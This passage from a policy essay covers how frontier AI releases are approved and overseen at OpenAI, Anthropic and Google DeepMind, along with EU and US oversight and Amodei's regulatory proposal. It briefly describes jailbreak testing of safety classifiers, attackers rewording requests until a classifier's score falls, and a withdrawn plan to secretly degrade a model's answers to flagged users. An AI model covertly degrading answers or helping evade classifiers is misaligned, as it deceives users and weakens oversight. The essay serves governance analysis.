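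Companies already produce parts of such a record. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, commits it to documenting why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and to including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are a better trigger for review than a date alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into numbered claims and lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

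The same report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. A model may well find errors that people missed, but it can't resign, pay damages or explain itself to a court, so its approval can't replace a person's signature.

The signatory should write the record before the release, and ideally someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should check it.

### Who decides at three companies

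At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The group can object but can't block the release. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. In the European Union, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee the largest risks.

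Anthropic's equivalent rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, requires regular Risk Reports on the company's models. Management makes most decisions. But according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision that rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to that from models already available. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of the company's directors.

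This extra approval applies when a company is most tempted to argue that its competitors' models are just as dangerous. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for management to pick lenient ones. Version 3.3, dated 26 May, changed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons but kept those powers.

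Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal governance councils, which approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The published rule doesn't require any outside body to agree, or specify where a council member can take an objection.

The three arrangements differ most in who can overrule management. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a body above management that can intervene, but a board committee that is told only "the classifier passed" has little reason to object. If it saw the whole record, it might notice the 40 attempts and the missing identity check.

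### Which rules a company can change alone

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months because rushed tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. That reason was sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but the company that broke the rule also judged the breach minor and changed the rule.

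Anthropic also sets its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them. One goal was to build a method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. The system could greatly improve Anthropic's estimates of how easy the classifiers are to bypass, but the result would be more convincing if an outsider had made the comparison.

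The law limits this freedom in a few places. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines if they don't. Developers can still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. OpenAI presents important framework changes to its board's safety committee and the directors of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their consent.

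OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers what the law requires, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go further. Anthropic likewise wrote a separate framework for the California law. To know whether a promise is enforceable, a reader therefore has to check which document contains it. The legal document may also lack a limit on how often a safeguard classifier can miss. The risk tiers in OpenAI's legal document set no such limit and describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help.

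### What outside bodies can see and stop

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Channel | Can it see the classifier's error rates? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, the Commission can demand them or test the model | Yes, within the EU |
| California's law | Only what the company publishes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Mainly what the company publishes or reports | No |
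| Illinois' audits, from 2028 | Possibly, depending on the audit's scope | Not through the audit alone |
| White House accord | An outside auditor could, with the company's agreement | No |
| US government testing before release | It can measure them if the company gives access | Not under the voluntary arrangement |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Probably, depending on their access | No |

The EU has the strongest powers. Companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to write down their criteria for accepting a risk and to include a "safety margin". In the Code, this means room for error between the estimated risk and the limit, not the harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose. OpenAI gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold whenever the company can't rule that out.

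Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so an unsafe model could reach the public before it acts.

Companies also report to the Commission on each model's risks and must keep the report current. OpenAI has committed to updating its report if something, such as a serious incident or a more capable version of the model, materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. A new bypass that raised a classifier's miss rate from 1% to 50% should also count, although OpenAI doesn't list that example.

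The state laws in the table rely more on disclosure. New York's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents quickly. Illinois also requires outside audits. An audit is useful here only if the auditor can examine the labelled cases and rerun the test, because confirming that a company followed its own procedure would not reveal a badly measured miss rate. California's law addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, so most of what a harassment or self-harm classifier misses falls outside it.

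Federal oversight is almost entirely voluntary. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September calls for internal controls and an outside auditor but has no legal force. The Miami Herald reports that a June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary government access to models. CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards that month, therefore has no power to act if it finds a dangerous miss rate.

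In June, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* calls the model important, if not vital, to the security of allied governments. Export controls can halt a dangerous model quickly, but if the government gives no reasons for its order, as Anthropic says happened here, the developer can't tell what evidence would restore access.

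Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September, OpenAI promised to do the same, and the first evaluators have started work at Anthropic. In principle, they could see failed attempts, internal objections and test sets that never appear in a published report. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who finds a problem can warn the company but can't block the model's deployment.

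### Anthropic's call for a power to block releases

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to close that gap. In June 2026, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks. His 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and limits on the pace of development.

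Under the second principle, government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, but the essay proposes no values for them. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. A decision record could then serve as evidence in court of whether a company took reasonable care.

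The proposal goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices and that Politico obtained in October. The draft would have allowed blocking only for models that threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that offering such a draft even as a starting point was a bad sign.

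A threshold for deployment needs to specify how likely a harm is as well as how large. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year, the classifier misses 1% of them, and one miss in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1% a year. Two regulators who agreed on all these numbers might still disagree about whether that risk counts as a threat.

Some critics think Amodei is asking for too much. In August, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei has also faced the related charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves. According to Fortune (2026), he responded that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and exempt smaller ones. Such exemptions protect small competitors,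 but the rules could still favour Anthropic over its largest rivals.

A regulator should assign outside evaluators and require them to disclose their funding and personal ties, because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluators has influence over them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that the evaluators in the proposal it criticizes would be people whom Anthropic's associates fund or know personally, but it overlooks the role the proposal gives to government testers.

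Others think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and testing but doubts that they would be effective, because a company could satisfy the wording of a reporting rule without revealing much. This is a serious problem for classifier results, since a company could truthfully report a miss rate of 0.5% on easy cases it chose itself. To prevent this, the law would have to let the tester choose the cases.

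Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has questioned whether public release should be the main checkpoint. She told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that commercial pressure would tend to rush any required pre-launch test. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they are public. This would also cover internal use, where several of OpenAI's incidents began. But a model released the day after a quarterly assessment could be in public use for three months before the next one, so regular assessments would work better alongside a release check than as a replacement for it.

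Congress may not adopt any of this. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have shown more interest in AI rules, but according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the White House may still resist.

### Notice, appeal and reporting

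A classifier's mistakes affect people who had no part in the decision. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, the user needs to know that it did, roughly why, and how to get a person to review it. Fable 5's apps tell users when a weaker model has answered. OpenAI lets customers appeal some cybersecurity suspensions, but it cannot unblock an individual identifier, and a right of appeal does little for users if nobody can carry out the result. A developer should let a classifier impose only restrictions that the developer can reverse.

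Harmful use that a classifier misses mostly hurts people who aren't users. If an attacker uses a model to break into someone's computer, the classifier doesn't notify the victim, who may never learn that a model was involved. These people need a way to report harm without an account. OpenAI accepts reports of possible incidents through support tickets and external forms, and California has a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents to the state.

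Employees may know about a problem before anyone else. In February, Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches of its scaling policy, and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option matters when deployment depends on a score threshold or an override, because a junior engineer may notice that the deployed version isn't the tested one without being sure that this breaks a rule.

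### The plan to degrade answers without notice

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it planned for the model to give worse answers, without telling users, to requests that a classifier flagged as work on building frontier language models. Anthropic withdrew the plan within days and made the safeguard visible, acknowledging that this would mean more false alarms.

A developer may have to block a wider range of requests to get the same protection if its safeguard is visible, because someone who sees a block learns which wording triggered it and can try another. Suppose a hidden safeguard would affect 1,000 of every million harmless requests and a visible one 3,000. The visible safeguard would interrupt three times as many people, but they would know to rephrase the request, appeal or use another tool. People affected by the hidden safeguard might spend days looking for a fault in their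 own work, or rely on a bad answer.

Hidden degradation also makes the classifier harder to evaluate. Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the measured false-alarm rate would be lower than the true rate. An outside evaluator might also underestimate the model's capabilities. For these reasons, the visible safeguard seems better even if its false-alarm rate is three times as high. The exception is perhaps a very dangerous request where any feedback would help an attacker, but even then an auditor should know about the hidden degradation.

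### What to publish and what to show only to auditors

Some details of a classifier are much more useful to attackers than others. Knowing that the threshold is 0.20 is of little use to someone who can't see the scores. Access to the scores is dangerous because an attacker can keep rewording a request until its score falls. A table of miss rates by language or method of attack is also dangerous because it shows where the classifier is weakest. Publishing an overall miss rate for each broad category of harm, with the number of cases and the false-alarm rate, helps attackers much less and lets the public judge whether a claim like "over 99%" is meaningful.

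The developer can therefore publish the overall rates and the reason for the threshold, and give the rest to auditors in confidence. Amodei's proposal similarly sends sensitive material to independent evaluators or regulators. The auditors should receive the labelled cases, the scores, the detailed error rates and the full decision record, including the failed attempts. They should also run the classifier on harmful cases of their own, because otherwise they could only check the developer's calculations.

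A weakness of confidential access is that the public has to trust the auditor. The auditor can make this easier by publishing who paid for the work, what the company refused to show, and whether the evidence met the limit the company set beforehand. If the company redacts any of the auditor's report, the published version should show where.
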